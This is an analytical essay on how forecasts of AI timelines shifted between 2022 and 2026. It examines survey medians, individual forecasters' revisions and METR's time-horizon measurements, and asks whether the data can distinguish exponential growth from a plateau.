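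Suppose a forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and then 1, when the event happens. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, for a total movement of 0.43, but the uncertainty removed is only 0.25. This pattern suggests a forecaster who overreacts to each piece of news and then has to backtrack.

One such path can't show whether a forecaster overreacts or underreacts. A perfect forecaster might begin every question at 0.5, receive one clue that moves the forecast to 0.8 or 0.2, and then learn the answer. Four times out of five the clue points the right way, and total movement is 0.13. One time in five it misleads, and total movement is 0.73. Over many questions, movement averages 0.25, which equals the uncertainty removed, although no single question gives that figure. A forecaster whose average movement is well above the uncertainty removed has been overreacting to noise, and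 one whose average is well below it has been too slow to react.

The test is hard to apply to AI timelines because it needs repeated probabilities for a fixed event, such as "human-level AI before 2030", and most forecasters publish only a median date. Having many forecasters doesn't help much, because they all read the same news. A hundred people whose forecasts rose and fell together in 2025 provide little more data than one forecaster. For now, the only way to judge a swing in timelines is to look at the evidence forecasters had when they changed their forecasts.

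### The survey shift after ChatGPT

AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. One question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in a 2016 survey. It was 2060 among 738 researchers in the summer of 2022, and 2047 among 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. The median date moved only one year earlier between the first two surveys, which were six years apart, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

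Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. ChatGPT made a vivid impression, but it was a smaller technical advance than it seemed, because developers had been using closely related models for months. GPT-4 was a large advance. No survey took place between the two releases, so it is unclear how much of the shift each one caused.

The lack of change in forecasts during the six years before 2022 is at least as suspicious as the jump afterward. That period included GPT-3 and most of the early evidence that language models improve predictably as they grow. If researchers ignored that evidence and then reacted to a chatbot, their behavior would fit Griffin and Tversky's account well.

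The 13-year shift isn't a reliable measure of how much expectations changed, partly because the 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two. Answers also depended heavily on the question's wording. Some respondents were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which ought to be a similar date, and their median went from 2164 to 2116. The gap between the two wordings in 2023 was 69 years, about five times the 13-year shift. We can safely conclude that researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, and had good reason to, but not that they had thought carefully about how much sooner.

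### 2025: excitement, then disappointment

The next swing began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, in late 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, they suddenly seemed able to do many things that earlier models had failed badly at. In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis put AGI three to five years away, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expected the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre within two or three years.

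*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, then reached a very large audience and gave readers a date to anchor on. Its writers expected a superhuman coder to arrive about a year and a half later than it does in the scenario.

By January 2026 the mood had reversed. The Metaculus median for AGI had moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033, a delay of 28 months. Few people had given AGI much chance of arriving in 2025, so although the passage of time could explain part of the shift, most of it must reflect a change of view about the years ahead.

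Some evidence supported moving to later dates. Many people in the industry had hoped that training models on mathematics and code would make them equally good at messier work, but it didn't enable them to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at one AI company told Wiblin that he had lengthened his own timeline because this ruled out a plausible route to very rapid gains. Analysts also found that much of the improvement came from giving models more time to think, which companies could not keep increasing at the same pace. Anyone who had counted on either source of progress was right to forecast a later date.

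The reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was much less justified. The Epoch Capabilities Index placed the model in the middle of the faster trend that began in 2024, yet a common view in the media was that it was a failure and that AI progress had more or less stopped. An on-trend result supports a steady-progress forecast over a plateau forecast, and it should disappoint only people who expected progress to speed up. The model's name probably added to the disappointment. People remembered the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and expected another, but they had already seen much of the progress since GPT-4 in o1 and o3.

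Others made too much of the forecasters' retreat. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, pushed back his forecast for AGI, Marcus concluded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term "and never was". Marcus noted that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not arrive this decade. But someone who thinks so can still give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030.

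### A revision with its reasons attached

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also moved his forecast to later dates that summer, but he quantified the change. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives his probabilities for the full automation of AI research and development before and after the change.

| Full automation of AI research | At the start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
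|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Greenblatt had thought it plausible that companies would expand reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) so much in 2025 that models would reach eight-hour horizons by August. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, nearly two doublings short. Greenblatt still estimated that horizons had doubled faster in 2025, about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 over the longer run. But he noted that a single jump at o3 could explain the faster pace, with progress since then close to the old rate.

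Working forwards, he thought AI research might speed up substantially once models could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Horizons would have to double every 96 days to reach that point by the start of 2028, and he gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he expected the remaining steps to full automation to take more than a year. He also stated the best argument against his revision, that a year of fast progress should make people more confident that the trend will last until 2033, but he gave more weight to the fact that no unusually fast breakthrough had come.

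The drop from 25% to 15% implies a likelihood ratio of about one half. Readers can dispute that number, but most announcements of a changed timeline don't give them enough detail to do so. Because he gave probabilities for fixed dates, one could also apply Augenblick and Rabin's test to his record.

A commenter objected that Greenblatt was relying too heavily on a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, or to avoid alarming the public, while it kept working on stronger models. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write up a year's worth of changes, and that a different title might have been more accurate. His reasoning supports this, because it depends on how fast horizons grew across several companies' models. The objection applies more strongly to commentators who announced the end of progress on the day GPT-5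 came out.

### The reversal after Claude Opus 4.5

The pessimism faded early in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and programmers tried it over the holidays. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had dismissed the output of AI agents as slop and thought AGI was a decade away. By December, according to Twyman, he was calling the new coding tools an earthquake in his profession. Wiblin recorded an episode on January 29 to explain why timelines had lengthened, but by February he had to add an update to the published version explaining why they had shortened again.

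The best measure available that winter hardly showed what the programmers had seen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a record, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. The upper end of the 50% estimate was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of long tasks in its test.

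Steady progress can make agents useful quite suddenly, so they weren't necessarily wrong. But a jump in usefulness should change forecasts of revenue and adoption much more than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the February update for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin thought that the calm in October had probably been excessive and that the new urgency probably was too.

Greenblatt also revised his view after comparing new results with his earlier estimate. He had expected models' horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that the real figure was around 20 times, and possibly well over 100. He thought horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. He noticed his error, which was large but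 confined to one kind of work, because he had written down what he expected.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. The AI Futures Project credited Opus 4.6, released in February, rather than the release that had impressed programmers over the winter.

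Kokotajlo based much of his shift on measurements. METR's new task set showed a faster trend, three more models had continued it, and he cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Another part of the shift came from his impression of Opus 4.6, which seemed so capable that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each it brings his forecast date forward by roughly six months, a third of the total shift.

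Lifland's forecasts over a longer period show how many other things can change a forecaster's estimate. Each forecast is a median for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of the forecast | Median | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | an early forecasting model gave sooner dates than expected; AI did well on research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | two versions of the forecasting model put a superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028 |
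| July 2025 | 2033 | corrections to the forecasting model; evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | first results from a new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | faster growth in METR's horizons |

Lifland's date moved four years later between April and November 2025, mostly because the group corrected its own equations. The date would have changed even if no company had released anything, although the shift looks like part of the general disappointment with GPT-5.

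Forecasters' own judgement also adds noise. Under the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter placed his medians between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland on both milestones. He said his views "aren't that stable on reflection". A forecaster whose median can move that far on reflection alone has little reason to read much into a shift of a few months after a new release.

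### A wide gap, and a quiet summer

In April and May, while the AI Futures Project was moving to earlier dates, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel of AI experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Lifland's date for a roughly similar level of ability was about 15 years earlier.

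The definitions explain some of the gap, because a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the panel's milestone for years. Conservatism of the kind Edwards described, or over-extrapolation by people who study METR's graph every day, could explain some of the rest. We can't tell from the gap which group is mistaken, but it does show that the swings of 2025 and 2026 took place among a small number of people who follow AI closely, while many other informed forecasters' estimates stayed decades away from theirs.

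In August the AI Futures Project barely changed its dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two ways of forecasting when an automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that both gave him nearly the same date as the original method, which is based on time horizons, and he became somewhat more confident.

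Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it appears, because one person chose the inputs to all three methods. The speedup method, for example, assumes that the speedup minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo started from a twofold speedup and thought a 20-fold speedup would be enough for an automated coder, which requires just over four doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that each doubling took about 3.5 months, but he used five, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. A doubling time of 3.5 months gives a date of about November 2027, while five months gives about May 2028. Someone who already expects mid-2028 can easily find five months more sensible. The authors acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased them, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

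### November 2026

On November 10, five days after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, the AI Futures Project announced in the title of its next update that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". Its three forecasters now saw a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

This was the largest swing of the period and the best supported by evidence. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had lowered the group's estimate of the speedup from AI, and METR had now measured almost exactly that quantity. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own staff had not expected a substantial one. A large response was justified because the finding contradicted written predictions on the point that matters most to the forecast.

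Part of the response was late, however, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. The finding is also less certain than a three-year change in a median suggests. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves. That same month, Naam told forecasters to update in the opposite direction because the gap between benchmarks and real work was widening. Dates from before and after the summer are also not quite comparable, because since August the AI Futures Project has assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its earlier forecasts did not assume this.

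Mowshowitz thought the forecasters were moving in the right direction, but in thezvi he worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility. His own estimate for an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 was a little under 50%. He also asked people who had just changed their forecasts whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph. Anyone whose date depends on extending the latest rate is that sensitive. METR's interval for the speedup runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and in a forecast where AI progress feeds on itself, that difference can shift the predicted date by years.

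## Whether capability data can tell a plateau from steady growth

A forecaster who extends the latest rate of progress assumes that the curve will keep its shape. For most of the way to a plateau, the data would look the same as they would under steady growth, so over that stretch they can't support the assumption. Most of the argument is about METR's time horizons.

### When the two curves separate

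Take a logistic curve with ceiling K, and let E(t) be the exponential with the same early growth. The logistic then equals

E(t) / (1 + E(t)/K).

When the exponential E reaches a tenth of the ceiling K, the logistic is E/1.1, only about 9% lower. At the logistic's inflection point, the exponential has reached K and the logistic K/2, a gap of a factor of two, or one doubling time. The exponential takes 3.3 doublings to get from the first point to the second, or about 14 months at the 131-day doubling time that METR published in January 2026.

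METR's error bars are wide compared with these gaps. Its January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729, roughly a factor of two in each direction. Measuring one model exactly at the inflection point could barely show that growth had slowed. Correcting the analysis can also change an estimate by more than the 9% gap. In March, METR fixed a mistake, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert.

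Having many models helps because some of their errors cancel out. But nobody knows the early growth rate in advance, and an exponential fitted to all the data can hide a bend because the fitted growth rate is slower than the early one. In the invented example below, models follow a logistic curve exactly, with a ceiling of 40 hours and an early doubling time of four months. The exponential is the best fit to the first five models on a logarithmic scale.

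| Horizon in hours at month | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True logistic curve | 2.4 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 13 | 20 | 32 | 38 |
| Fitted exponential | 2.5 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 13 | 22 | 64 | 187 |

The exponential comes within 9% of all five models, even though the fifth is already at the inflection point. Its doubling time is 5.2 months instead of four, and METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 includes both values, at 107 to 161 days (about 3.5 to 5.3 months). Sixteen months later, the steady-growth and plateau forecasts differ by a factor of five.

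The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. Suppose the exponential trend in earlier models predicts a horizon of 10 hours for a new one. If its measured horizon is 9.1 hours, the formula gives a ceiling of about 100 hours. A measurement of 8 hours would give a ceiling of 40 hours, and 9.9 hours would give 990. At 10 hours or more, the formula would give no ceiling. METR cites this instability as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve. Its other reason is that it has seen no evidence of slowing. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because the five models in the table would show hardly any slowing either.

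### A sigmoid that bends in 2025

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they do exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before they published, whereas METR's original paper had reported that such a fit puts it far in the future.

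Only three of the 15 models came out after that date (Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max), so there is little evidence for a bend. The disagreement also illustrates METR's complaint about logistic fits. Two teams fitted logistic curves to similar data, and one put the inflection point in the past while the other put it in the future.

Their second model separates two sources of ability:

horizon = γ<sub>1</sub> × base × (1 + γ<sub>2</sub> × reasoning).

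"Base" ability is what a model can do without extended reasoning, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. Each follows its own sigmoid. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point on November 21, 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning reaches its inflection point on June 6, 2026.

Because the two parts multiply, rapid growth in one can make up for a slowdown in the other. The paper proves a general version of this for the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and stops growing after the last one does. On this account, horizons will flatten unless there is another breakthrough.

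The proof doesn't quite match the history, because METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, while the proportional growth rate of a sigmoid, or of a product of sigmoids, can only fall. Unlike the single sigmoid, the fitted two-part model can reproduce a speedup, because its reasoning term switches on partway through.

Ge and colleagues fitted the single sigmoid by minimising squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its exponential by minimising squared error in the horizon's logarithm. The reported errors score both curves on the horizon itself, which favours the sigmoid. Its mean squared error is 27.4, against 339.9 for the exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

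Whether error is measured in minutes or doublings matters because horizons range from seconds to hours. Suppose a curve predicts 20 seconds for a model with a two-second horizon, and 80 minutes for a model with a 100-minute horizon. The squared errors are 0.09 and 400 in minutes, but 11 and 0.1 in doublings. Early models can therefore have almost no effect on a curve fitted to minutes, and missing one recent model by 71 minutes would account for the exponential's whole error.

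Another result from the same comparison shows that these errors are poor evidence about shape. Ge and colleagues also tried their two-part model with exponentials in place of sigmoids, and its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve. That version includes METR's curve as a special case, with the reasoning term set to zero, so it could not have done worse if they had fitted both to the same target. But they had fitted it to a third target, AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks. The sigmoid version, fitted the same way, had an error of 204.

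All these errors are also *in-sample*, meaning that the researchers tested each curve on the same AI models they had used to fit it. Extra adjustable parameters make an in-sample fit look better whether or not they improve predictions. METR's exponential has two parameters, the single sigmoid has three and the two-part sigmoid has six.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They call the comparison unfair, say that data alone can't rule out either view, and describe continued exponential growth as plausible. They say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and the algebra above supports that claim. But nothing in the fits justifies the stronger claim in their abstract, that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods.

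### What the next models did

METR's figures give an idea of how far the next model overshot the sigmoid in Astral Codex Ten's chart. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of around 100 minutes on the tasks the paper used, so a curve with its inflection point there would level off at roughly 200 minutes.

METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, about seven weeks before the paper, but the paper did not include it. That estimate couldn't refute the curve, because its interval ran from 110 minutes to 21 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence against the curve, because its lower limit was 5.3 hours, or 318 minutes. METR had switched to a new task set by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the curve's ceiling by the same proportion brings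 it only to about 310 minutes, which is still below that lower limit.

The old exponential did little better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and a seven-month doubling time would have raised that to 3.3 hours a year later, well short of the 12 hours observed. The two-part model also failed. Its projection stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 3, 2026, when that exponential would have reached less than six hours from the same starting point. METR had already put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. That leaves a faster exponential and a sigmoid with a much higher ceiling.

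A revised version of the paper, *Position*, appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The original title was a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, and the new one is a claim that they are not. In its abstract, *Position* still places the inflection point in the past, and it now also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. That is a good idea, but the sigmoid would have failed such an evaluation, because horizons added more hours each month when they should have added fewer after an inflection point.

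### Which exponential, and which curve

METR's doubling time depends on which models it includes and which tasks it uses.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 older tasks | Doubling time, 228 newer tasks | Yearly growth on newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 2019 figure for the newer tasks uses the older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On the newer tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and those for recent models rose, which steepened the trend. METR thinks the two sets of tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty. A steady-progress forecaster could therefore defend anything from 3.6-fold to 17-fold growth next year. A drop from 17-fold to 3.6-fold growth would be a drastic slowdown but not a plateau.

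The time scale may also be uneven. METR's method assumes that a task gets harder by the same amount each time the time it takes a human doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

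Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the best models crossed the easy stretch of the scale, so some of the speedup in that period may come from the scale itself. The scale can't explain all of the recent pace, because OpenAI's o3 was already past the easy stretch in April 2025, with a horizon of 121 minutes on the newer tasks. The horizon then doubled about every four months, reaching 12 hours with Opus 4.6.

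The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests the shape of progress more directly. It replaces METR's two-stage method with a single statistical model based on educational testing. Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty that depends partly on its length and partly on chance. The post then tries four paths for ability over time. One is a straight line, which means exponential growth in horizons. Two can bend upwards, and one levels off.

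All four curves fit the data about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differ by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities match the actual success rates almost equally closely. But their forecasts differ widely. For tasks that take a person a month, the straight line reaches a 50% success rate in September 2028 on average, and the faster of the two upward-bending curves reaches it in November 2027. The levelling-off curve almost never reaches that rate.

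The post estimates that, if growth is exponential, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. A forecaster can know the current rate fairly well and still know little about the shape of the growth curve. The post also fits a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date. The estimated date barely moved from where the initial assumptions had put it, so the data contained almost no information about that date.

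Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, replied that data from older models would rule out some of the curves. He guessed that an exponential, or something slightly faster, would fit the whole period best. The post's author then refitted all four curves to all available models, and the gap between their scores shrank to about three points. But the longer series had a visible kink that none of the smooth curves fit well.

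These intervals are too narrow because the post treats the human times as exact, even though METR only estimated some of them. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

Horizons at 80% success depend even more on the method. METR's figure was 42 minutes for the model Kwa took to be Opus 4.5. The post's estimates were about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length and about five minutes for a task picked at random. The second estimate is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. Kwa disputed the five-minute figure. Anyone who wants to show that reliability has stalled will need to use the same definition for every model.

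### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Redefining the horizon can also change the shape of the trend. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed 50% success rate is an odd standard for human-level ability, since people also fail more often as tasks get longer. It proposes defining the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for the testers, but its horizon under the proposed definition was about 4.5 hours.

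On this human-relative measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months on METR's measure over the same period. The post also compares an exponential with a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It uses *Akaike weights*, which divide 100% of the support between the curves based on how well each fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. On METR's measure the exponential gets 55% and the hyperbola 45%, but on the human-relative measure the hyperbola gets 99%.

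The definition explains why. Plot the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length, and METR's formula gives a straight line for the model and another for the human testers. If α is the height of a line and β is how steeply it falls, the two cross at

log h = (α<sub>model</sub> − α<sub>human</sub>) / (β<sub>model</sub> − β<sub>human</sub>).

If a model's success rate falls at the same rate as people's as tasks get longer, the denominator is zero and the horizon is infinite. Slow, steady improvement in β can produce this result, so an infinite horizon on this measure doesn't require ability to accelerate.

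Claude Opus 4.5 showed how unstable the result is. Its β was 0.40 and the testers' was 0.38, which gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The previous leading model's horizon was 440 minutes. The testers' results imply that people succeed at 16-hour tasks 22% of the time, but METR considers its testers poorly motivated for long tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed at those tasks 50% of the time, Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 36 minutes, slightly below its predecessor's 39.

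The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally, and notes that the Akaike weights depend on its choice of AI models, which left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. The theoretical argument is sound, in that AI could overtake people at every task length while METR's 50% horizon was still finite and growing at a steady rate. But the data give no reliable date for this, and they don't show that METR's measure is growing faster than exponentially.

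### When models outgrow the tasks

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR's set had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The interval for its estimated time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a 12-fold range, or more than three and a half doublings.

METR's formula shows why the upper end grows so fast. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the model solves 70% of the longest tasks, the formula puts its 50% horizon at 43 hours. If it solves 80%, the estimate is 80 hours, and if it solves 90%, the estimate is 205 hours. With only ten such tasks, one more success can more than double the estimate. A faulty task that no model could pass would lower the estimate, and could make steady growth look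 like a plateau.

An exhausted task set can therefore produce a false plateau or a false acceleration. In April Lee pointed out that the apparent speedup after Opus 4.6 might be a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR's warning about estimates above 16 hours came on May 8, eight weeks before Ge and colleagues' two-part forecast was due to diverge from METR's exponential. The measurements therefore became unreliable shortly before they could have helped to tell the two forecasts apart.

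METR has since added harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) set out METR's latest results for public models on November 20. The full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. So METR's newest data show no sign of a plateau in software work that a computer can check.

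The trend is unclear on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR does rate recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year ago were clearly below it. That is progress, but two grades a year apart can't show whether it is speeding up or slowing down. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on tasks that need judgement to remain hard to establish.

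### Results that would separate the forecasts

The fairest test is to fix each curve in advance and see which one better predicts the results of later models. A researcher can also run this test on old data by fitting the curves to models released before 2025 and predicting the results of those released during 2025. Extra parameters then give a curve no automatic advantage, because a curve that bends to match noise in old results will tend to predict new results poorly.

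The curves also need a common scoring method. Each curve could be used to predict the probability that a new model will solve each task, and a *proper scoring rule* could grade those predictions. Under such a rule, forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they believe. Fithian used proper scoring rules to compare ways of estimating horizons. They would settle the argument over minutes and logarithms, because every forecast would be about the same successes and failures.

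Such a test takes time. In the example with the 40-hour ceiling, a year after the inflection point the logistic curve is at about 36 hours and the fitted exponential is at about 109. This threefold gap is larger than the factor of two in METR's interval for Opus 4.5, so one good measurement could begin to distinguish the two curves. Forecasters should also specify whether unreleased models count, since a public record can flatten only because companies hold models back.

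To distinguish 36 hours from 109, METR needs tasks of about that length. In its previous expansion, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The main difficulty is the cost of timing people on such long tasks. Three attempts at each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, or $360,000 at $150 an hour.

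A different kind of measure might avoid the problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, although METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models had up to $10,000 each, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 achieved no gain that held up to checking, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The test has no pass mark, but it covers only one project, and six models are too few to show the shape of a trend.

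Researchers could test both Ge and colleagues' curve and their explanation for it by running the same models with reasoning switched on and off, where developers allow it. If the two-part model is right, horizons without reasoning should have been levelling off since late 2024, and the gain from reasoning should have started to level off in mid-2026. METR's existing tasks may be enough to test the first prediction, because models without reasoning have shorter horizons.

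Training budgets provide another check. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing power. The computing power used for a method can grow 50-fold as its share of the total rises from 1% to 50%, but after that it can only double unless the total grows. The post predicts slower growth rather than a plateau, and outsiders could check the proposed cause if companies published the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning.

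The 80% horizon may already be growing more slowly than the 50% horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for AI agents on real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting the two rates for each month into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

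That calculation is rough because it uses only two ranges of task length and extrapolates well below both, although Naam's adjusted figure is also 16 minutes. If the pattern holds, a steady-progress forecast for OpenAI's 50% horizon and a near-plateau forecast for its 80% horizon could both be right.

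## Whether past progress is a reason to expect more

We can't yet tell from capability data which curve AI is following, so a forecast depends heavily on whether past progress is a reason to expect more. Some people argue from how long the trend has lasted, some from what happened to other trends, and some from the causes of AI progress.

### Lindy's law

According to *Lindy's law*, something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The name comes from a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long careers like theirs would last. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied the law to AI. His argument needs three premises:

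1. AI has been improving rapidly for *t* years.
2. Forecasters know nothing useful about when this will end.
3. The present is not a special moment, so it is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life.

Let T be the trend's total length. By the third premise, the fraction of its life that is already over, t/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within *s* more years if T is less than t + s, which is the same as t/T being greater than t/(t + s). The chance of that is

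1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s).

When s equals t, the chance is 50%, so the median remaining life equals the present age. Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within the next two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or about 22%.

In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar result without the third premise. Suppose the trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, and every value from 0% to 100% seems equally likely at first. Each year that the trend survives is evidence against the high values. After seven years, Bayes' rule gives a 20% chance that it ends in the next two. Long survival can justify expecting more even if the risk of ending rises every year, provided it doesn't rise too fast.

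The 22% depends on whether seven years is the median or the average time the trend has left. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but in his calculation seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of enormously long durations. If the average remaining life instead equals the present age, Ord's equations put the chance of an end within two years at 1 − (7/9)<sup>2</sup>, or 40%.

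The start date makes a bigger difference.

| Trend | Start | Age in late 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Scaling of language models | 2019 | about 7 years | 22% |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | 27 months | 47% |
| Faster progress at Anthropic | October 2025 | 14 months | 63% |

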